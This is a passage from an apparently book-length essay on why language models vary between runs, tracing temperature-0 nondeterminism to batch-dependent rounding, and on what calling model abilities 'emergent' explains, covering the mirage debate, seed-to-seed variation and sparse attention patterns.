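Both sides may be right about their own level of description. In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) call a system deterministic if its history up to any moment allows only one continuation. They show that a system can be deterministic when described in full detail and indeterministic when described more coarsely, because several detailed histories can look the same up to some point and then separate. The complaint has one possible outcome if we include the state of the generator, but four if we include only the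 weights and the text. List and Pivato argue that the chances at the coarser level are objective because they depend on what is possible at that level, not on what anyone knows. Schaffer would reserve the word "chance" for the most detailed level. For language models, at least, this disagreement doesn't change what anyone should expect a model to do.

Whether the randomness is real chance or missing information affects what people mean when they say "the model just happened to say that". On Laplace's view, they are reporting their own ignorance, so a customer can say it truthfully but an engineer who has read the logs can't. On Emery's view, they may mean that the model's weights and input did not determine the output.

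Neither view makes the remark a good explanation of a single answer. Emery's test concerns frequencies, and she leaves open whether a chance also explains each particular case. The model escalated this complaint instead of looking up the order because the program drew 0.75. If the program had drawn 0.5, the model would have looked up the order. This explanation is true, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with the next complaint.

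People usually want to know why the model gave an odd answer more than a negligible probability. If a model insults one customer in a thousand, the random draw may explain why it insulted this customer, but not why it is prone to insulting people. To explain that, we have to look at the weights and the prompt.

### Where variation enters an agent's run

So far, only the draw could differ between two runs. Many other things can differ between runs of an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The program reads the model's output as an action, such as a database search, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into layers.

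| Layer | What can differ between runs | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Numbers from the generator | Set the sampling seed |
| Serving | Rounding, grouping of requests, model version | Control the software and hardware, which customers of a commercial service usually can't do |
| Context | Documents, memories and instructions in the input | Save the exact input and reuse it |
| Orchestration | Retries, timeouts, rules for reading the output | Fix the software and the timing |
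| Tools and environment | Databases, web pages, the clock, people's replies | Play back recorded responses |

Small differences can grow as the agent goes on. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, an agent may search a database only for customers whose status is "active", or it may also include those whose status is "pending". The two searches differ by a few tokens but return different lists, and everything the agent does afterwards may depend on the list.

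Setting a seed fixes only the sampling. If an agent books the right flight on Monday and the wrong one on Friday, the cause may be a change to the airline's website rather than the model's randomness. To find the cause, one can replay the run and change one layer at a time, which is Woodward's test of a difference-maker. The replay requires a record of every input, tool call and result, since the final answer alone is seldom enough.

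### Why temperature 0 did not give repeatable answers

At temperature 0, a language model doesn't choose tokens at random, so the same prompt should always give the same text. It often doesn't, and the usual explanation combines two facts about computers.

The first is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When He added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, he got 102 different totals.

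Second, language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide the work among many cores running at once. If each core adds its share to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, which can vary from run to run. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in a passage of *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that He quotes.

He refutes this explanation with a few lines of code that multiply the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Language models do a great deal of matrix multiplication, which involves both rounding and many cores working at once. If these were enough to cause variation, some of the results should differ, but all 1,000 are identical to the last bit. Programmers mostly avoid adding numbers in order of arrival, either by letting one core do a whole sum or by combining partial sums from several cores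 in a fixed order. According to He, the calculations that produce a token typically include no sums that depend on which core finishes first.

The server groups requests from different users into batches to save time, and the size of these batches varies. A large batch gives every core enough work to compute whole sums by itself, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may change as well.

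The server is therefore deterministic, in that the same set of requests always produces the same answers. But users can't see one another's requests, so the variation looks random to each of them. This can also happen on other kinds of processor.

He tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. At temperature 0, he asked it 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in 8.

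He then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When they split a long sum, for example, they always cut it into pieces of a fixed length. This time all 1,000 texts were identical.

This is strong evidence, because the new kernels still rounded numbers and ran on many cores. The experiment covers only one prompt and one model, but it is hard to see what else could have reduced 80 texts to one. Batch size may not have been the only cause, however. The server can also process a long text all at once or in parts, and the new kernels have to keep the order of addition the same either way.

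Making answers repeatable slows the software. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. The new matrix multiplication was only about 20% slower than the standard routine, and He attributes much of the remaining delay to software not yet optimised.

The old explanation was right that rounding is part of the cause. If computers didn't round, the order of addition wouldn't matter and all the texts would have been the same. But the computer rounded by the same rules in all 1,000 runs, so rounding alone can't explain why eight of them differed from the other 992. Something else must have varied between the runs, and the old explanation was wrong about what it was. People who believed it could easily conclude that using GPUs made the variation unavoidable,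 when it came from a choice about how to divide up sums.

A user could still say that the model gave "New York City" by chance, in the sense that nothing they sent determined the answer. But we shouldn't say that the model has a 0.8% chance of giving that answer, because the proportion depends on how busy the server was and might be quite different on another day. The 0.202 in the complaint example depends only on the weights, the input and the temperature, so we can expect it to hold as long as those stay the same.

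### How much difference rounding makes

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out a long chain of thought before answering. When it used a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of its answers to a set of maths problems differed between at least two of the combinations. With a 32-bit format, which rounds much less, only 2.2% did. So rounding affects whether runs diverge at all.

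In one case where two runs diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models often give their top two tokens similarly close probabilities. These models also write more, which gives small differences more opportunities to affect the result. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the 16-bit format, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

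Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran each test prompt 50 times, alongside different prompts each time, and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The results were similar across four models from different companies, four types of GPU and models of very different sizes.

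The variation was largest for probabilities in the middle of the range and negligible near 0 or 1, which follows from the softmax function. If there are only two possible tokens and rounding raises the first token's score by 0.04 relative to the second's, a probability of 0.5 for the first token becomes 0.51, while a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.9904.

Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones. These results may not conflict, because Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware setups and Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch. Several months after He's experiment, Fu and colleagues still mention the unpredictable scheduling of parallel work as a source of the variation, but their measurements don't depend on whether that explanation is right.

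Rounding also matters above temperature 0. In the complaint example, the boundary between looking up the order and escalating the case is at 0.637. If the generator produces a number very close to 0.637, a tiny rounding difference in the probabilities can move the boundary past that number, and the model will take the other action even with the same seed.

Rounding differences can even spoil training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's answers and another uses them to update the weights. If the two round differently, the model is trained on answers that a slightly different model produced. In one of He's experiments, this mismatch made the model's rewards collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when he made the two programs agree exactly, and also when he kept the mismatch but applied a standard correction.

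Fu and colleagues suggest that we may be able to judge from a single run how much rounding could affect an answer, by looking for places where several tokens had substantial probabilities. The same check is useful when a model produces a strange output once and nobody can reproduce it. If the strange token had a probability of 0.4, the model was likely to produce something like it sooner or later, and the weights and the prompt need investigating. If the token's probability was close to 0 and the temperature was 0, rounding is very unlikely to be the cause, and it would be better to check whether the model received the input everyone thinks it did.

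## Is "emergence" an explanation, a description or a sign of surprise?

When a model's odd behaviour is too regular to attribute to chance, people often call it emergent. They may mean that it arises from many simple parts, that nobody could have predicted it, that it follows laws of its own, or only that they didn't expect it. Some of these claims conflict.

In its broadest sense, "emergence" means that a whole has a property its parts lack. A watch can tell the time, but none of its cogs can. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties in this sense. Every language model has them too, since no single weight can translate French.

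### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau gives the word a narrower meaning. His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of square cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours.

The R pentomino is a pattern of five living cells in Conway's Game of Life that grows irregularly and scatters debris across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to play the game. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

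Bedau calls a state of a system weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, such as the starting arrangement, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step at a time. He doesn't intend this as a remark about human ignorance, because even Laplace's vast intelligence would have to run the simulation, though it could do so much faster than we can.

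Strong emergence is a bolder idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the British philosopher C. D. Broad held in 1925 that an emergent property cannot "even in theory" be deduced from complete knowledge of the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, nature must contain extra basic laws that connect brain states with experiences. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no sign that scientists need it.

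### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denies that we could reconstruct the rest of science from those laws. Large collections of particles behave in new ways, and we need new concepts to understand that behaviour.

One of his examples starts with ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, a heavier molecule of the same shape, does this at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed it in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns inside out at ordinary temperatures. Chemists can therefore treat its left- or right-handedness as a fixed property, although the laws that govern its atoms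 are the same for left and right.

At the higher level we often get a simpler theory. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking any molecules. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, state the condition for such a theory to work. Let a be a detailed state of the system, let E_micro be the rule that moves it forward in time, and let Φ be a map that throws away most of the detail. A higher-level theory with its own rule, E_macro, works if

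Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

We get the same answer whether we run the detailed rule and then discard the detail, or discard the detail first and then run the simpler rule. This is unusual, because discarding information normally ruins a prediction.

One example is the glider in the Game of Life, a pattern of five living cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To find where a glider will be after 400 steps, we can apply the birth and death rule to every cell 400 times, or we can divide 400 by four and move the glider 100 cells along the diagonal. Both methods give the same answer as long as nothing gets in the glider's way.

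A lone glider is therefore not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because we have a shortcut for predicting it. The R pentomino's final size is weakly emergent, as far as anyone knows, because nobody has found a shortcut for predicting it. Yet admirers of higher-level theories call things like gliders emergent, and so does Chalmers, because he defines weak emergence as what we wouldn't expect from the rules. Someone who says "emergent" without explaining further could mean that there is a good shortcut or that there is none.

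Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, tries to combine the two ideas by requiring both that we can't derive the large-scale states without simulation and that we can describe them compactly. One of Bedau's own observations seems to meet both requirements. Most random starting patterns in the Game of Life soon produce a glider, and we can sum this up in a single probability, but we have to run many games to find it.

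### Two charges against the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* criticises the use of emergence as an explanation. He argues that the common definition, complex behaviour arising from the interaction of many simple elements, fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent tells us almost nothing about it. We can't predict anything new and the crash is as mysterious as before, but we feel as if we had learned something. As a test, Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and asking whether we know any less.

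He has no objection to the verb "emerge". According to quantum electrodynamics, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and we can judge that theory on its merits. But nobody would explain gravity as "arisence" because it arises from the curvature of spacetime. Similarly, "the goblins emerged from a reward signal that favoured creature words" explains ChatGPT's habit, but "the goblins are emergent" does not. The same complaint applies to saying that opium causes sleep through its "dormitive virtue", although that phrase at least identifies opium as the source of the effect, while "emergent" identifies no source.

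People disagree about what the word "emergence" excludes. A reader once told Yudkowsky that superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, was a perfect example of emergence. He replied that non-superconductivity was emergent too, and that this was the problem. As commenters on *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, recall, another reader disagreed, arguing that a material that doesn't superconduct is made of smaller pieces that don't either, so nothing new has appeared. A third reader pointed out that ordinary conduction doesn't exist at the level of quantum fields, so it has emerged as well.

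Both readers can be right. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield treats emergent behaviour as novel and robust relative to some comparison class. One reader compared the material with smaller pieces of itself, and the other compared it with quantum fields. Calling behaviour "emergent" does rule something out once we name the comparison, but people rarely name it.

In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, the philosopher John Heil objects instead that when we can't derive life from chemistry, say, we conclude that life is something over and above the chemistry. The magazine's introduction calls this "mistaking gaps in explanation for gaps in reality". Heil adds that philosophers who disagree about causation can still agree on examples of it, whereas rival accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different things. In *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023),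 he criticises Jessica Wilson's book *Metaphysical Emergence*. Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) describes emergent things as depending on their material parts but being partly independent of them in what they are and what they cause.

The history of superconductivity shows why Heil's warning is reasonable. According to Anderson, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did so. Anyone who had concluded in the meantime that superconductivity needed a basic law of its own would have been wrong. But the warning applies to strong emergence, not to the views of Anderson or Bedau, who both deny that emergence leaves any gap in nature. Even for strong emergence, Chalmers has arguments that don't rest only on the failure of existing explanations.

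### What the word can tell us

Several commenters on LessWrong defend the word "emergence" because it rules out rival accounts. On their view, calling intelligence emergent means that it arose from the bottom up, without a designer or central controller. The word could also rule out a special ingredient, such as the vital force that biologists once believed in. This is informative if somebody believes in the designer or the vital force.

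For language models, the obvious alternative to emergence is that someone put the behaviour there on purpose. When ChatGPT's users first noticed the goblins, "it's emergent" could have meant that nobody at OpenAI had told the model to mention them. Chalmers gives a similar definition, in which a property is emergent if it is interesting and wasn't one of the designer's goals. His example is an operating system that starts to overload at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. The goblins fit this definition well, because they were an unintended result of OpenAI's attempt to give the model a playful style.

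However, we learn about as much from this as we did from "tic", and less when nobody suspected a designer. Few people imagine, for example, that a programmer wrote a model's ability to translate French by hand. One of the LessWrong commenters also objects that giving a word a better meaning doesn't defend the people who were using it badly. That seems fair, because the reply helps only speakers who have a rival explanation in mind.

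Bedau's definition suggests another defence, that "emergent" can mean no shortcut exists. This is a claim about the system, and it could be false. Bedau admits that we can seldom prove it for a particular pattern, but he thinks there can be good evidence for it. A general result also supports him. One can build a computer out of patterns in the Game of Life, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

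But weak emergence is very common. Bedau calls it the rule rather than the exception, and concedes that a knife's capacity to slice bread may well be weakly emergent from its molecules. At temperature 0, we usually find out what a language model will write by running it, whether it mentions a goblin or adds two numbers correctly. So the lack of a shortcut can't explain why one model mentions goblins and another doesn't.

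Emergence could still explain why nobody predicted the goblins, but that is different from explaining the goblins themselves. Even then we should be careful, because, as Carroll and Parola remark, when something seems impossible to derive, perhaps nobody has derived it yet. Before training, someone could have tested the Nerdy reward signal, as OpenAI did later, and forecast more goblins. They couldn't have said which answers would contain them, but the habit was probably easier to predict than the R pentomino's final size.

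The best defence of the word "emergence" is that it can point to a higher-level theory that works. In *A better way of thinking about emergence*, Petter Holme proposes using the word for explanations of a whole's behaviour by its parts, and "causation" for explanations of one event by another at the same level. In computer models of starlings, for example, each bird follows simple rules, and these produce the flock's swirling motion and changes in density. Holme suggests that this is all we could want from an explanation.

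The rules for the birds explain the flock about as fully as we could want. The word "emergence" only says what type of explanation this is, and "causation" would be no answer to someone who asked why a bridge fell down. Holme's proposal does have the advantage that emergence doesn't depend on surprise, so a flock is still emergent after we learn how it works. Butterfield's has the same advantage, since he holds that emergence is logically independent of reduction, by which he means deducing the behaviour with the help of suitable definitions.

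### A compressed mechanism inside the network

Researchers on language models mostly use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In one often-cited case, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers separately dispute whether such jumps are real or depend on the scoring method. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, uses the word for a claim about a particular series of models, test data and metric, not for an explanation. Such a claim specifies exactly what needs to be explained.

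*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a score alone cannot show emergence. It asks for evidence that the network contains a small number of higher-level variables from which we can predict its behaviour without tracking individual weights and activations. For addition, these might be the digits in each column and the numbers to carry. A network that worked this way could get the same score as one that had memorised most of the sums, but only the first would have the kind of compressed mechanism the paper requires.

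Krakauer and colleagues are stricter about claims of emergence in language models than in crystals. When quartz forms under high pressure, it acquires electrical properties that nobody designed, because many simple atoms interact in simple ways. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every weight separately to fit an enormous amount of human writing. Training may therefore have copied an ability piece by piece from the data. A sudden improvement isn't enough to show emergence either, because a computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes the last loop and then work perfectly, and nobody would call that emergence.

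They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- a new organisation that comes with size and allows a simpler description
- an abrupt change of organisation, as when water freezes
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- new building blocks for encoding regularities
- skills that carry over from one task to another

OthelloGPT is one of the more promising cases of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues discuss. Researchers trained this small network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board, which seems like a compressed mechanism. However, another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that it produces the network's legal moves. They conclude that nobody can yet be certain this is emergence.

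By this standard, calling an ability "emergent" explains a lot about it, because nobody can justify the word without finding a good part of the mechanism. But this also makes the word useless at the start of an investigation, when people most like to use it. It also doesn't apply to abilities that consist of many unrelated tricks, however impressive they are.

Krakauer and colleagues also have a higher standard, "emergent intelligence", for systems that solve many different problems with a few compact ideas. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that human experts seldom meet it. Chess masters, for instance, lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. His argument is about what counts as intelligence, so it doesn't affect the test for single abilities. But if human skill is largely a store of specialised patterns, we shouldn't assume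 that everything a language model does well has a neat mechanism behind it.

### A defence of genuine emergence

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that the abilities of neural networks really are emergent, whether or not they appear suddenly. He has a good argument against defining emergence by size. If researchers had only ever built large models, they would have no small ones for comparison, so they couldn't call any ability emergent by that definition, but the abilities and their causes would be the same. Like Krakauer and colleagues, he concludes that we have to consider what happens inside the network.

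His positive case is close to Bedau's. We understand what each artificial neuron does, but we have no analytical method for predicting from this what the whole network can do, or for tracing its abilities back to its neurons. To find out which abilities a network will acquire, we have to train it. He adds that networks are extremely sensitive to small changes, and cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh.

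That experiment proves less than it seems to. In the fifty PolyPythias training runs, changing the seed mostly made little difference to how training went. So a tiny change may alter nearly every weight but barely affect the model's abilities. Similarly, climate scientists can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January.

Havlík also denies that a mechanistic explanation would do away with emergence. On one reading he is right, since physicists can explain superconductivity and it is still a standard example of emergence. But he also claims that a network is so complex that its general abilities can't be satisfactorily deduced, even in principle, from a detailed description of every neuron. He gives good reasons to think this would be very hard, but doesn't show that it is impossible. Heil's charge seems to apply here.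 Researchers also don't have to work neuron by neuron, just as engineers don't have to follow each molecule of water.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky that "emergence" merely names the phenomenon, and proposes that the most valuable abilities of language models are the ones that no set of human-readable rules can fully capture. This may be true, since rule-based programs never learned to converse. But we can't write complete rules for recognising a face either, and we can still find out which parts of the brain do it and what happens when they are damaged.

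### When "emergent" explains something

Suppose a new model turns out to be good at three-digit addition, and one of its developers calls the ability emergent. If she means that she didn't expect it, she is describing her own expectations. A colleague who had found a million worked sums in the training data would not have been surprised by the same model. If she means that nobody set out to teach the model arithmetic, she is ruling out one cause, and we can check the training records to see whether she is right. If she means that no one could have predicted the ability without training the model, she may have explained why the forecasts were wrong, but not how the model adds.

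She might instead mean that the network adds each column and carries the one. Then she has explained how it gets its answers, and we can test her explanation by blocking the carry. If she is right, the model should then answer 365 instead of 375 when we ask it for 127 plus 248. Her explanation would be just as good without the word "emergent".

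## What lay behind the sudden jumps in ability that were called emergent?

Three-digit addition was one of the abilities that made "emergent" a common word in AI research. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, models scored close to guessing until they reached a certain size, and then scored well above guessing.

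The size at which an ability appeared depended on the task and the model family. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights, but Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 did better than guessing only at 175 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering began to help at roughly 100 billion.

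Wei and colleagues admitted that they had few compelling explanations for the jumps. They suggested that a problem with many steps may need a network with many layers, and that a quiz may need enough weights to store the facts. Both ideas are sensible, but neither explains why addition should need 13 billion weights rather than 5 billion. Earlier, when the largest GPT-3 model could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. But Google's PaLM later did better than random guessing on the same test at 540 billion weights, without the changes they had proposed.

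### Marking answers all right or all wrong

Some of the jumps may have come from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each token | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
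|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When the model's accuracy on each token increases modestly, from 0.80 to 0.95, its score rises from 11% to 60%. A short test makes the change look even more abrupt. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

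Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility. In 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford turned it into a theory with testable predictions. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the finding that a model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct tokens, falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α for a model with N weights, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, then the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about

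[exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

This rises steeply when L is large, although nothing sudden happens to the loss.

Researchers tested whether the scoring method produced the jumps by asking GPT-3 models of different sizes to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to make each of the same answers correct, performance improved steadily. They also set more questions and found that even the small models sometimes got a whole answer right.

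Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice was correct. This is limited evidence, because those two scores may simply be the most popular. Rescoring is a better test, and for several tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also created jumps deliberately. They took small image networks that improved smoothly and counted only the images that a network reproduced to within a chosen error, which produced a graph that looked like emergence.

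The scoring method is a good explanation of why the graph of GPT-3's arithmetic was so steep, because the jump disappeared when the same answers were marked differently. It doesn't explain why larger models get more tokens right, or how any of the models adds. The jump is also still real for anyone who needs every digit of a sum to be correct, such as an accountant. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a coarse score and gradually under a finer one. That question matters less once we specify which of the two graphs we want to explain.

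Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute at his university, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, saying only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages. It explicitly doesn't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

The caution was wise, because a finer score removed the jump on some tasks but not on others. Many of Wei and colleagues' examples were classification tasks, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam, at different points in their training. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score. All three measures improved only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

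### Training the same model hundreds of times

Nearly everyone in this dispute looked at graphs with one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models at each size for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), changing only the training seed.

Zhao and colleagues used two simple tasks that a small transformer, the usual type of network for language models, can learn in a few hours. In one, the model counts from one number to another. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then has to produce sequences of 60. In the other, it trains on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then has to add numbers with 40. To make this feasible, it writes the answer backwards and gets hints about the position of each digit. They trained 250 models of each size for counting and 200 for addition.

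At many sizes, some models could handle the longer problems and others mostly failed, with relatively few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones.

A gradual change like this can still look sudden to someone who trains one model at each size. In an invented example with four sizes, a failed model scores 5% and a successful one scores 95%.

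| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | One possible series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 95% | 95% |
| Very large | 80% | 77% | 95% | 95% |

The average rises by 18 points at every step, but no single model scores near the average. A researcher with one model of each size will see only scores of 5% and 95%. About 54% of such series have one clean jump, at the medium, large or very large model. In about 39%, a larger model fails at some point where a smaller one succeeded. The remaining series are flat.

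Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their real runs. With one seed, the counting scores jumped from one model size to the next, while with another they rose almost in a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each series is a set of separate random draws. The average counting score fell over a range of widths before rising again, because fewer runs succeeded even though the successful models kept improving.

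For addition, Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The models still divided into two groups, so the right-or-wrong marking hadn't created the split.

They also tried larger models already trained on ordinary text. Training those from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 different resets.

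When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. At more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models reached that level consistently at 10%. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that such a clear split would arise from a distribution with a single peak. The loss on the training text, however, had one smooth peak across the 80 runs, so the failures weren't simply runs where training had gone badly overall.

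This is good evidence that results can split into two groups under a continuous measure. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The groups differ mainly in whether the models give a valid answer at all. The experiment shows that models can learn or miss a format in an all-or-nothing way, but it provides much less evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

A model that fails may also have learned a different rule. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fitted the practice questions. Most of the six-layer models always applied the correct rule, and some always applied the wrong one. Three-layer models mostly scored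 around 70%, apparently because they hadn't learned either rule properly.

One sudden change remained after these checks. On the addition task, models with too few layers or attention heads never succeeded, but some slightly larger models did. On the counting task, every one-layer model, however wide, failed on the longer sequences, although it was almost perfect at the lengths it was trained on. Wei and colleagues' suggestion about layers therefore seems right for these tasks. But the minimum size was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so someone who had only one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

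We can now replace "the ability emerges at this size" with "this share of runs succeeds at this size". The new statement explains more because we can use it to work out why jumps occur at different sizes in different series and why a larger model sometimes does worse. Zhao and colleagues also specify the chance setup and measure the probabilities, which few people do when they attribute something to chance. They don't tell us what happens in a successful run that doesn't happen in a failed one.

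### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference inside the network. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and passes on information from them in those proportions. These weights are the head's attention pattern. At the start of training the pattern is roughly uniform, so the last token in a 100-token text receives about 1% of its information from each token. A pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

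Many simple abilities depend on sparse attention patterns. Suppose a prompt contains a list of numbers ending in 8 and 9, then repeats the list up to the 8. To continue with 9, a model can use two attention heads, neither of which is much use without the other. One attends to the preceding token and so records, at the position of the first 9, that an 8 came before it. The other, working at the final 8, attends to the position with that record and copies the 9.

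Baherwani and colleagues studied the fifty Pythia training runs in *PolyPythias*, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run comes with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, mostly 1,000 steps apart. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable.

At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the repeated list task by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it sooner on average. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and when they did, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Three other tasks gave similar results: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

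This variation is compatible with the steady training that *PolyPythias* reported, because models with similar average scores can still disagree on many individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models with different seeds scored only about 0.5. Baherwani and colleagues also found that a model could learn different examples of the same task at different times, so a test with many examples would show a more gradual improvement than theirs did.

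Next they tried to bring out an ability early by patching, which means copying part of the internal activity of one run or model into another to see what changes. They took the first checkpoint that gave the correct token and the one just before it, and ran both on the same prompt. Then they made one head at a time in the earlier checkpoint use the later checkpoint's attention pattern, changing nothing else. They excluded heads that had only shifted attention weight to the first token of the text, and from the rest picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token. Patching all 16 heads at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

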